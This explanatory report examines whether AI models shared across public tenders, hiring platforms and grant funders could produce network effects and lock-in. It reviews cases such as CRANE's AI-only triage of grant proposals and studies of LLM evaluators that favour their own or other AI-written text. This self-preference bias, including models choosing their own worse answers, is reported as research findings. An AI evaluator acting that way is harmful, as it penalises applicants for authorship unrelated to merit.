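# Network effects from dependence on a dominant AI provider in contracts, jobs and grants

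## What is the claim about a dominant AI evaluator?

Employers, public buyers and research funders increasingly use AI models to score, rank or filter applications. A provider, meaning a company that develops and sells access to an AI model, may sell the same model to many of these institutions. The claim about a dominant AI evaluator is that this overlap could reinforce itself. If the model slightly favoured applicants who used the provider's products, more applicants would adopt those products, the same applicants would win repeatedly, and everyone involved would find it hard to leave the provider. No study has observed the whole process, although researchers have examined several of its parts.

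An imaginary company with twelve employees makes leak sensors for water pipes. In one spring it bids for a city maintenance contract, advertises for an engineer and applies for an innovation grant. The city scores bids with a model from provider A. The jobs platform uses the same model to rank vacancies for job seekers and applicants for the company. The grant agency uses it to cut four hundred proposals to sixty before its expert panel meets. These institutions have no dealings with one another and each has its own criteria, but the same model has evaluated the company three times, so any quirk in how it scores the company's writing may affect all three results. The recruiting part of the example resembles a proposal in OpenAI's *Expanding economic opportunity with AI*, which describes a jobs platform with a track for local businesses and local governments.

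In all three decisions, A's model is the evaluator, the AI model that scores, ranks or filters applications for an institution. At the grant agency it is a gatekeeping evaluator, because a low score ends the application before a person considers it. The company probably also uses an AI model, the writer model, to draft the bid, the advertisement and the proposal. The writer model may come from A or from a competitor. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between evaluator and writer, and points out that a gatekeeping evaluator's wrongful rejections are harder to correct than its wrongful acceptances. An interview will probably expose a weak candidate who got through on a good letter, but a strong candidate whom the evaluator filters out never reaches the interview and cannot learn that the choice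 of writer model decided the outcome.

### Network effects, switching costs and tipping

The rest of the claim uses terms from the economics of competition. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people or institutions use it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) defines a direct network effect more strictly, requiring that both the payoff from adopting a product and the incentive to adopt it grow with the number of other adopters. For example, a social network account is worth little to someone whose friends don't use the network, and it becomes more valuable with each friend who joins.

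In an indirect network effect, a product becomes more useful to one group of users as a different group grows. An online marketplace, for example, becomes more useful to buyers as more sellers join, and vice versa. The effect does not always run both ways. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Market tipping* (2025), a guide to how one firm comes to dominate a digital market, gives the example of newspapers, where advertisers gain from more readers, but readers may gain nothing from more advertisements or may like the paper less.

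A switching cost is the money, work or risk involved in changing provider. Klemperer traces it to any investment in the current seller that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one. Someone who leaves a social network loses contacts and old messages. A city that replaces its evaluator has to run a new tender, retrain its staff and check whether the new scores mean the same as the old ones.

Switching costs and network effects both keep customers in place. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, distinguish them by whom the seller gains power over, which is the same buyer at a later date for switching costs and other buyers for network effects. Switching costs alone can hold existing customers without attracting new ones. In some of the models that Klemperer surveys, a firm with many captive customers would rather charge them higher prices than compete for new customers,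 so its market share tends to shrink.

Multi-homing means using several competing providers, as people do when they keep accounts on more than one social network. It weakens the leader's position because a smaller rival can win users without persuading them to leave the leader. But people may not multi-home even when they easily can. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority notes that most people use only one search engine, although a second is free and one click away.

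Tipping is the point after which a small lead grows until one provider holds most of the market. It depends heavily on expectations. If people believe that a social network will win, they join it, which makes the belief come true. Early users therefore matter more than later ones. The Danish authority regards strong network effects as essential to tipping but apparently not sufficient. It also looks for conditions such as high switching costs, little multi-homing, economies of scale or a data advantage. It treats scale and data as separate from network effects. For example, a large search engine improves by learning from many queries, but nobody chooses it in order to be where other searchers are.

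### The five links

The full claim about AI evaluators needs five things to be true:

1. Many institutions choose the same evaluator.
2. The evaluator gives some applicants an edge unrelated to merit.
3. Applicants move to the provider whose products bring that edge.
4. Early wins make later wins likelier.
5. Leaving the provider becomes costly.

Researchers discuss reliance on a shared evaluator as algorithmic monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use the term for a domain in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions; others extend it to many decision makers who rely on very similar algorithms. Such reliance is a realistic starting point. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that few institutions have the resources to build their own system, and Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, start from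 the observation that many employers screen with algorithms from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes the fear that some individuals could find themselves "locked out of the market" when the shared algorithm rates them badly. Sharing an evaluator spreads any advantage or error it has across more decisions, but it need not make those decisions worse. Hedden and Raghavan argue that one system that packages many algorithms together can do at least as well as the same algorithms used by separate decision makers.

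Research on AI in hiring has mostly examined demographic bias, as Pagan and colleagues note, but a demographic edge gives nobody a reason to change writer model. Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by people or other models, could give them one. If A's writer model helps the sensor company explain its product clearly, and the evaluator rewards the clear explanation, the evaluator is working as it should. Self-preference gives an edge only if two bids of the same quality receive different scores. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) adds a distinction between the thing being chosen, such as a sensor or a research project, and the text that describes it. An evaluator that favours AI-written descriptions is in effect treating prose style as evidence about the thing described, and style is usually poor evidence of that.

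Applicants will move to the model with the edge only if they notice the edge or at least believe in it. A rejected applicant rarely learns which evaluator read the application, let alone why the score was low. Rumour may be enough, since a writer model is cheap to try. But the low price also weakens the claim, because a company that can afford two subscriptions can multi-home, drafting each bid with whichever model it thinks the buyer's evaluator favours.

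**Cumulative advantage** is a process in which winning once raises the chance of winning again. A company can win repeatedly without it. If the evaluator gives the company the same small bonus in every tender, the company will win more often than it should, but its chance in the next tender is the same whether it won or lost the last one. Cumulative advantage requires that the win itself change something. The city contract might give the company a reference for its next bid, or the money to hire a better engineer. Laurito and colleagues describe how the same process affects those who lose. People passed over by biased decisions lose income and access to capital, and the resulting gap can then look like a sound reason for the next institution to reject them. They are writing about people without AI help, so applying their argument to the customers of rival providers extends it.

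Laurito and colleagues acknowledge an old objection to any account of this kind. The economist Gary Becker showed that under perfect competition the effects of biased employers disappear over time. But bias can last in later models that include market friction or less than fully rational actors. The objection also seems weaker for a city or a grant agency than for a private employer, because a city or agency doesn't go out of business when it picks the second-best bid.

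Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe how a model becomes harder to replace as it adapts to a customer's preferences and writing style. An institution might also hesitate to switch models because doing so would break a series of comparable scores. The closest published statement of the compounding claim is narrower. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) suggest that an advantage that persisted over repeated hiring cycles could produce "lock-in", meaning that the writing styles of dominant models would become entrenched among applicants. A style can become entrenched even if its provider doesn't stay dominant, because competitors can train their models to imitate it.

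Each of these conditions can hold while the others fail. Institutions could share an evaluator that favors no writer model, and the same person might still lose everywhere because the evaluator repeats one mistake about them. Applicants could all write with A's model while cities change evaluator at every tender. Past winners had advantages long before anyone used AI to read bids. Evidence for one condition is therefore not evidence for the next. If each of the five conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about 17 percent of the time. The conditions may well reinforce one another, which would raise that figure, but that would need evidence too.

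### Why bias alone is not a network effect

Suppose that A's evaluator adds two points out of a hundred to any text by A's writer model. Writing with A then adds an average of 0.2 points per application if one institution in ten uses the evaluator, and 1.6 points if eight in ten do. The writer model therefore becomes more valuable to applicants as more institutions adopt the evaluator, which is an indirect network effect running from institutions to applicants.

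Now the share of institutions stays at eight in ten, and the number of rival applicants who write with A varies. If no rivals write with A, adopting A's model moves an applicant from level with the field to 1.6 points ahead. If all of them do, it moves the applicant from 1.6 points behind to level. The incentive to adopt is 1.6 points either way, but an adopter's position gets worse as others join. Klemperer's definition requires both to grow, so there is no direct network effect among applicants. A cut-off or a fixed number of winners would complicate the arithmetic, but rival bidders still would not benefit one another by joining, as friends on a social network do. The arithmetic describes the growth of a gate tax, the price of the AI help an applicant needs to avoid a lower mark from an AI evaluator. Laurito and colleagues also call this burden a "tax".

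The process reinforces itself only if institutions also gain from using A's evaluator because many applicants write with A's model. A jobs platform can provide such a gain, since employers go where the applicants are. The gain is much less obvious for a city that merely buys access to a model to score bids. Bids written with a single model may even be harder to tell apart, which would leave the city worse off, like a newspaper reader faced with too many advertisements. If there is no such gain, applicants follow the institutions' choice without influencing it. The bias may still be serious and unfair, but it does not by itself give provider A a growing hold on the market.

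### Who would benefit?

Three groups could gain from a dominant evaluator, and they gain in different ways.

Applicants who use the provider's tools gain from self-preference even if the provider earns nothing from them. Their advantage depends on how the evaluator responds to their text, so a company that drafted its bid with a free version of A's model would have the same edge as a paying customer.

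The provider and its partners can gain without such an edge because institutions pay for evaluations. They could gain more through provider favouritism, a model's tendency to favour the products or interests of the company that made it. Suppose two firms offer the city leak-detection software, one built on A's model and the other on a competitor's. An evaluator with this tendency would favour the software built on A's model even if a person had written every word of the bid. Providers have a stake in such contests. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, observe that providers that build, buy and invest in applications compete with startups that depend on their models.

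Past winners gain from their record, whichever writer model they use and even if the evaluator is neutral. Their interests can conflict with those of the provider's customers. If the incumbent on the city's maintenance contract writes its own bids and the sensor company uses A's model, an evaluator that favours A's prose helps the newcomer. Self-preference would then work against cumulative advantage, at least until the incumbent bought access to A's model too.

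## Where do AI systems already help decide contracts, jobs and grants?

The first of the five links requires many institutions to choose the same evaluator. AI systems already help decide contracts, jobs and grants, in roles that range from summarising an application for an official to rejecting it before anyone reads it. A summary leaves the decision with a person, although an omission can still hurt the applicant. A score or rank influences the decision more, especially if the person making the final decision has hundreds of other applications to review. If nobody checks the system's rejections, it is a gatekeeping evaluator.

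### Contracts

A contractor has sued over a $450 million US Army contract, alleging that the Army used AI inappropriately in awarding it. Robles (2026), in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, reported the lawsuit in August and wrote that the Defense Department increasingly uses AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations.

The contractor's account is an allegation. A court would have to decide separately whether the Army used AI on the bids, whether any such use broke a rule or departed from the criteria given to bidders, and whether it changed who won. What the AI was used for also matters, since a summary that left out a bidder's main strength could do as much damage as a low score.

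In large US federal competitions, a team of officials usually evaluates the bids and one official, the source selection authority, makes the award, so an AI system only advises, at least formally. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, an agency of Congress, which checks whether the evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria but does not rescore the bids. An AI score without recorded reasons would be hard to defend in such a review.

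For the first link, the growth in defence use matters more than who wins the lawsuit. A defence contractor may have only one large customer. If that customer ran all its tenders through one evaluator, the contractor would face the same model in every bid to that customer, even if no other institution used it. The lawsuit alone is not evidence of a shared evaluator, because an agency can also misuse AI in a single award, with a tool it never uses again. Defence practice is only a loose guide to a city contract like the sensor company's, where the sums are smaller and fewer staff are available to read the bids.

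### Jobs

Hiring offers more direct evidence that several institutions rely on one evaluator. The vendor pymetrics built its assessments around short computer games, and a machine-learning model scores how applicants play them. In their study of four million job applications, Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 pymetrics models screened applicants at more than one company. If one of these models rejects an applicant at the first company, it will also reject them at the second, whatever the second company's recruiters would have thought. Recruiters can choose only among the applicants who pass, so the model's rejection is final.

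These models are an older kind of tool than the language models in the sensor company's example. A language model can read a CV or cover letter, summarise it for a recruiter, score it against the job description or rank it among the others. A model that scores game play reads no prose, so it cannot prefer text written by a particular language model. The pymetrics evidence therefore supports the first link, but it does not show whether self-preference creates the second, an edge unrelated to merit.

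A vendor's market share could overstate or understate how many customers use the same evaluator. Two customers of pymetrics may use different models, while customers of different vendors may rely on the same language model if both vendors built their products on it.

Surveys of employers need similar care, because an employer that has a chatbot write its job advertisements and one that lets a model reject applicants can both truthfully say they use AI in hiring. A company that sells screening software and runs such a survey also has an interest in making its product look normal. Even an honest count of employers would not show the share of applications that pass through a given model, which is the figure needed for the first link. If 10% of employers use the model but receive half of all applications, the typical job seeker encounters it in half of their applications. Outsiders can rarely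 work out this share. Bommasani and colleagues describe access to data as a limit on the whole field, and theirs is the first dataset to show how deployed algorithms treated the same applicant at several employers.

### Grants

Research funders have a practical reason to automate. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders were on average 57 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared (Times Higher Education, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, 2026). Bids for the European Union's Marie Curie fellowships rose by 142 percent. AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that funding has also tightened, with fewer opportunities in some areas and more pressure on researchers to win the remaining grants.

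Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe an early pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona in *AI-Assisted Prescreening of Biomedical Research Proposals* (2024). An algorithm looks for immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. A news summary, *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, gives figures for one round. The system, which combined three algorithms trained on successful past applications, flagged 122 of 714 proposals as unlikely to be funded. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 of them and rejected the other 76. The remaining 638 went to specialist reviewers, and 34 received funding. The two reviewers overruled more than a third of the flags, which suggests that they read the proposals and did not just approve a list. If the foundation had relied on the algorithms alone, it would probably have rejected those 46 proposals before peer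 review.

The Clothworkers' Foundation, a British charity funder, has had two members of staff assess each of the 1,430 eligible applications it has received this year. In July 2026 it began testing a system from the vendor Plinth AI that checks eligibility and scores applications against the foundation's own framework. Civil Society's *Grantmaking foundation announces trial usage of AI in assessment process* (2026) reported in October that the foundation had compared the system's judgements with those of its staff and decided to let it replace one of the two assessors. Staff have the final say when they disagree with the AI, which has no authority to reject applications. It will still influence rejections, because when the remaining assessor is doubtful about an application and the AI scores it low, there is no disagreement to settle and no second person who might have argued for it.

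#### The CRANE case

In 2026 a British research network, the Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE), went much further. The University of Oxford leads the network, which has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Greenberg reported in *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. The EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research.

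CRANE (2026) published a call for pilot projects on 15 June, offering up to £50,000 per project from a total of about £580,000. Researchers had to register their interest by 13 July and submit full proposals by 31 July, and CRANE expected to tell them the outcome by 11 September. One of the call's three themes was human–AI collaboration, including ways to avoid automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine's output) and to keep "meaningful human control".

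Under the call document, CRANE would recruit reviewers from its own members, and an award panel would then rank the applications, identify any that were not fundable and consider the balance of topics. The document allowed applicants to use AI in writing their proposals and allowed CRANE to use unspecified AI tools "in initial assessment". Reviewers would remain accountable for their reviews, and the panel would make the final ranking decisions.

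On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed that CRANE had used AI to reject half of the proposals before any person saw them. CRANE could point to its warning about initial assessment, but an applicant could reasonably have taken that paragraph to mean that AI would help a reviewer who was responsible for the result. The applicant would also have expected the panel to decide which proposals were not fundable.

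Academics objected, and the criticism also reached UKRI. By 5 October, CRANE had committed to redoing the review for all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Applicants were supposed to have their results more than three weeks earlier, and the first projects were due to start that month.

CRANE is a clear case of a gatekeeping evaluator in real use, but not of a shared one, because it involves a single call by a single network. It is also slight evidence against the fifth link, the difficulty of leaving, because CRANE dropped the tool's results within ten days of the first report. That was probably easier for CRANE than it would be for a funder that had used the same evaluator for years and wanted to keep its scores comparable.

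#### UKRI's own position

In the same month, UKRI announced eight measures to modernise its assessment of grants, as part of a plan to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. It is testing triage, but with its own staff doing it. For AI-assisted assessment, it is starting with a retrospective trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made, so no applicant can lose a grant because of the trial.

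In December 2025, the Innovation and Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* had already recommended that UKRI use AI for administrative stages such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. The CRANE case shows how much this advice depends on what counts as pre-screening. Checking that a proposal is within the word limit is administrative, but rejecting half of the applications looks like peer review, even if the funder calls it triage.

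UKRI is also funding research into more ambitious uses. Its Metascience Unit has awarded Francesco Osborne of the Open University about £200,000 to test AI in four roles, according to the university's Knowledge Media Institute (*SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*). The AI would reject weak proposals, act as a third reviewer, combine other reviewers' opinions, or work as a set of specialist agents that each score one criterion, such as originality.

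### How closely do models agree with human reviewers?

Osborne also helped run the largest test so far of language models on recent British proposals. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications made in 2023 to the EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. UKRI required this because the proposals were confidential and had to stay on a secure system with no internet connection.

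The researchers gave each model the funders' published criteria and asked it to score each proposal from 1 to 6. They varied the wording of the request and averaged up to ten scores for each proposal. They then compared each model's ranking of the proposals with the ranking implied by the human scores, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

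The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, but it agreed with individual reviewers less than they agreed with each other. Its rank correlation was 0.26 with the average score of the initial reviewers and 0.17 with the average score of the panel members, who see the shortlisted proposals later. The 0.26 is higher than the correlation of 0.24 between two individual reviewers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. An average of several reviewers is easier to match than one reviewer's score because some of their individual quirks cancel out.

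| Funding call | Proposals | Gemma and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and one panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 524 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 709 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 282 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| ESRC 2 | 752 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mean | | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The gap is small for reviewers and large for panellists. The panell
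ists' gap may be partly due to the procedure, because they read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably brought them closer together. Gemma was not given those scores or comments, and it had only the vision and approach sections of each application because UKRI supplied nothing else. Thelwall and colleagues therefore regard their correlations as conservative. They also did not test the large commercial models, so their results set no upper limit on what AI can do.

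All of these numbers look low partly because the human scores are so noisy. If each reviewer's score is a shared judgement of quality plus an independent error, even a perfect reader of the shared judgement would correlate with a single reviewer at only about 0.49, the square root of 0.24. One reviewer would correlate with the shared judgement at 0.49, and Gemma at about 0.38. The assumption is generous to reviewers, who may also share biases, but it shows why a correlation of 0.19 is less weak than it looks.

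Thelwall and colleagues calculate that someone who always picked whichever of two proposals had the higher Gemma score would agree with the human average between 57 and 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how many strong proposals a cull like CRANE's could remove. If both sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.26, rejecting the bottom half on the model's scores without a human check removes about 32 percent of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in the top tenth. Rejecting only the bottom 17 percent, the share that "la Caixa" flagged, removes about 7 percent of them, before any human reinstates a proposal. CRANE's tool may have been more or less accurate than Gemma.

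Thelwall and colleagues consider the correlations too weak for AI to replace experts on the final panel. They think it could help with triage, serve as one reviewer among several, or act as a check on bias. In exceptional cases they would consider letting AI decide alone, for example on grants too small to justify the cost of expert review. CRANE's smallest grants, at £10,000, might be close to that small. Thelwall and colleagues also worry that applicants would start writing for the AI instead of for experts, which is the behaviour that the third link requires.

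Gemma's narrow range of scores, a less prominent result, is relevant to the second link. In the first EPSRC call, its scores had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 0.29 points, compared with 0.82 for the human reviewers. If a model with that spread gave some applicants an extra 0.1 points for a reason unrelated to merit, a proposal in the middle of the field would overtake about 13 percent of all proposals. The same bonus from the human reviewers would move it past about 5 percent. Thelwall and colleagues did not look for such a bonus, but if a funder ranked proposals by AI scores, one would affect the ranking more than its size in points suggests.

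### Which models are behind these systems?

It is unknown whether one underlying model serves contracts, jobs and grants anywhere. Vendors rarely disclose which model they use, and a vendor's name doesn't show whose model it is. The Clothworkers' Foundation deals with Plinth AI, for example, but a vendor of that kind can build its product on a model from a much larger provider. Where the maker of a system is known, the models come from different sources: pymetrics trained its own models for hiring, "la Caixa" uses algorithms trained on past applications, and Thelwall and colleagues ran a Google model on UKRI's secure system.

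The last of these arrangements can produce algorithmic monoculture with much less dependence on the provider, although the claim about a dominant evaluator tends to combine the two. If every funder in Britain downloaded Gemma, the monoculture would be complete. They would all share its quirks, and a proposal it misjudged could fail everywhere. But Google would not need to see any applications and could not cut the funders off from the copies they already had. The funders would therefore depend on Google much less than if they bought access to a model on its computers.

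Institutions that buy a finished product may know less about their evaluator than funders that run their own. In the sensor company example, the city, the jobs platform and the grant agency could sign contracts with three different vendors and still send the company's applications to the same model. A vendor could also replace the model inside its product between funding rounds, so a company that applied in both rounds would face two different evaluators under the same product name.

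## Does an AI evaluator favour applicants who use the same AI?

Several research teams have tested the second link, an advantage unrelated to merit, by giving AI evaluators texts that differ only in who wrote them. The evaluators usually choose AI-written text over human-written text, and do so more often than people do. But rival applicants can write with AI too, so the claim about a dominant provider holds only if the provider's evaluator favours text by its own model over text by competitors' models. The evidence for that is weaker and varies from one model to the next.

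### How researchers measure self-preference

If an engineer applied for the sensor company's vacancy, a researcher could have two models each write a cover letter from the engineer's CV, then have an evaluator score both. The engineer's qualifications stay the same, so any consistent difference in score must come from the text. Laurito and colleagues took this design from research on discrimination, in which economists sent Swedish employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names.

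Some experiments ask the evaluator to choose between two texts, while others ask it to score each text separately. When asked to choose, many models tend to pick whichever text comes first. In one of Laurito and colleagues' experiments, Meta's Llama 3.1 chose the first option 73 percent of the time. Researchers deal with this by showing each pair in both orders or by randomising the order.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that open-weight models showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two texts than when they scored each one alone. Seeing both texts may make it easier for a model to recognise its own. A city that scores each bid separately should therefore expect less self-preference than paired comparisons suggest.

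Differences in quality are harder to rule out. If a model writes clearer letters than its competitors, it should give its own letters higher scores. Researchers can ask people to judge the same texts and count as bias only the extent to which the model favours its own letters more than people do. They can also adjust statistically for features such as length and readability, but no list of features captures everything that makes a letter good. Tasks with a checkable answer, such as maths problems, avoid this difficulty, but a cover letter has no correct answer.

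### Why might a model prefer its own text?

An AI evaluator might favour its own model's text because it recognises that text, because it prefers a style that the text happens to share, or because the text is better. If recognition is the cause, only applicants who use the evaluator's own model gain. If style is the cause, customers of any competitor whose model writes in that style gain too. If the text is better, the evaluator is right to favour it.

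The main evidence for self-recognition comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The study used summaries of news articles written by people, Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without special training, GPT-4 was 73.5 percent accurate at telling its own summaries from the others. After the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own work, accuracy rose above 90 percent. Across the trained models, self-preference increased linearly with self-recognition.

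Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. When they attached false labels to the summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles. The labels made no clear difference on the other set, and they had no clear effect on Llama 2. All three models were worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one summary at a time, which is how an institution would usually score applications.

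*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains the preference by familiarity, which it measures by perplexity (how badly a model predicts the words of a text). Compared with human raters, the models gave higher marks to text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. A model usually predicts its own text easily, so it would rate that text highly even without recognising it as its own. Text by a competitor's model could score well for the same reason.

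Familiarity cannot explain everything. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models judged selections that they or other models had made, so there was no prose style to recognise. Their preference for their own selections was no longer significant after adjustment for quality and each judge's severity, but their scores for identical items changed when the researchers altered the label naming the author. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports no such label effect on average in 108 comparisons, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rated cybersecurity plans labelled with their own names. Applications rarely name the model that wrote them, so labels probably matter little now. They could matter more if institutions made applicants disclose which model they used.

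The evidence that models prefer their own work because it is better is strongest where a computer can check the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested models on problems in maths, general knowledge and programming. The models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, and they mostly chose their own answers because those answers were right. In maths problems where only one of two answers was correct, the largest models were right more than 95 percent of the time when they chose their own. But when Alibaba's largest Qwen model was wrong and its competitor was right, it still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time.

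Even that figure may overstate the bias, because a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad answer from another model. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, authorship does not explain its choice. About half of the earlier findings they re-examined lost statistical significance. On one set of everyday requests, a small Llama model chose its own worse answer 39 percent of the time, only 7 percentage points more often than it chose another model's worse answer. For Google's Gemma 2 9B the difference was 23 points, so some self-preference remains.

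Newer models are no more consistent in favouring their own work. Pombal and colleagues asked models whether a piece of work met a list of specific criteria, and compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. In a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures, although 97 percent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares two small error rates. On medical advice, it was about one and a half times as likely. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, favoured its own code but showed no sign of favouring its own medical advice. A funder would therefore not necessarily remove self-preference by replacing an overall score with a checklist.

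### AI text against human text

Laurito and colleagues tested choices closer to those an institution makes. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from a shopping website, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, then had models write their own versions. For each product, the models received a title and a list of features but not the original description. For each paper, they received the full text without the abstract, with instructions to match the original abstract's length because their abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long.

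Evaluators then recommended one product, paper or film from each pair. Thirteen research assistants, six per set, made the same choices without knowing who had written what. Laurito and colleagues count only the difference between the two groups' choices as bias.

| Item described | Writer model | AI evaluators choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
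| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The difference for GPT-4's text is 53 percentage points for products but only 17 for papers. In a 2024 version of the study, Laurito and colleagues called the diagnosis of discrimination "clear" for products and "inconclusive" for papers. People preferred the human product descriptions, so the evaluators weren't responding to a sign of quality that people could see. For papers, people preferred GPT-4's abstracts too, and those may simply have been better. An abstract is also a sample of the paper's writing, whereas an advertisement's prose is weak evidence about the product. Grant proposals are probably more like the papers, because a reviewer can reasonably take a muddled proposal as a sign of a muddled project.

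The published version makes a stronger claim for all three experiments together, but it still relies on a small group of human raters. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defended the comparison against criticism by pointing out that professionals often write product descriptions and that academics write abstracts with great care. They accepted that the evaluators might be responding to "stylistic regularities" in AI text, which then make the product or paper itself seem better. They also agreed that the experiment needs larger and more varied groups of people.

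Laurito and colleagues derive the idea of a gate tax from these results. If the city's evaluator marks down human prose, companies have to pay for AI writing help to make up for the evaluator's fault, and those that can't afford it or don't know how to use it lose contracts they should have won. The size of the tax depends on the price of a model that writes well enough to avoid the penalty.

An AI evaluator can favour text from another provider's model over human writing. In the 2024 version of the product experiment, GPT-4 chose its own descriptions over the human ones 88 percent of the time. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, chose GPT-4's descriptions 95 percent of the time. A city that used Mixtral to evaluate applications would thus have given applicants a reason to pay OpenAI.

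Xu and colleagues found an even stronger preference for AI text in hiring. They took 2,245 CVs that job seekers had written before language models were widely used and replaced only the short summary at the top of each. Evaluators compared two summaries of the same person and chose the stronger one, without seeing the rest of the CV or a job description. Half of the original summaries were 50 words or shorter.

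After adjustment for features of the text, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67 to 82 percent against the human summaries. The figure is a difference between two probabilities, so 82 percent means that GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91 percent of the time and an equally good human one about 9 percent. Smaller models showed much less, with 28 percent for Mistral 7B, about 12 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and no significant preference for one with 1 billion. Paid annotators also compared some of the pairs, and GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries even where the annotators thought the human one was better.

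Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the evaluator's own model, and the evaluator shortlisted four of the ten entries. An unbiased evaluator would pick two of each kind on average. The entries with AI summaries were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

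That range does not predict what would happen on a real shortlist, where candidates also differ in experience and prose would have less room to decide the result. The simulation also compares AI text only with unaided human text, a comparison that matters less as more applicants use AI. Many people probably use models to polish an existing summary rather than write a new one, and in that case the preference weakened but did not disappear.

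### One model's text against another's

Xu and colleagues also compared three models' summaries with one another. The table gives each evaluator's preference for its own summaries over a competitor's, as a difference in the probability of selection. A negative number means the evaluator chose the competitor's summaries more often.

| Evaluator | Competing writer | Before adjustment | After adjustment for text features |
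|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 | 69% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 28% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | 45% | No strong preference |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −39% | Negative |
| Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | 1.6% | Little preference |
| Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 | −6.7% | Little preference |

Only DeepSeek-V3 consistently preferred its own summaries, and adjustment removed most of that preference. Before adjustment, all three evaluators chose DeepSeek's summaries over those of either competitor in these tests. An employer who screened with GPT-4o would therefore have helped applicants who used the Chinese competitor DeepSeek's model, which is the opposite of what the claim about a dominant provider requires.

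When Xu and colleagues used the annotators' judgements of quality in place of the text features, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over a competitor's. But they had few judgements, and the estimates are very imprecise. Llama's estimated preference for its own text over GPT-4o's, for example, was 13 percent, with a plausible range from −22 to 47. In the version where models revised existing summaries, Llama did show a substantial preference for its own text over GPT-4o's, so the result also depends on how applicants use the writer model. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their providers have since released several newer generations.

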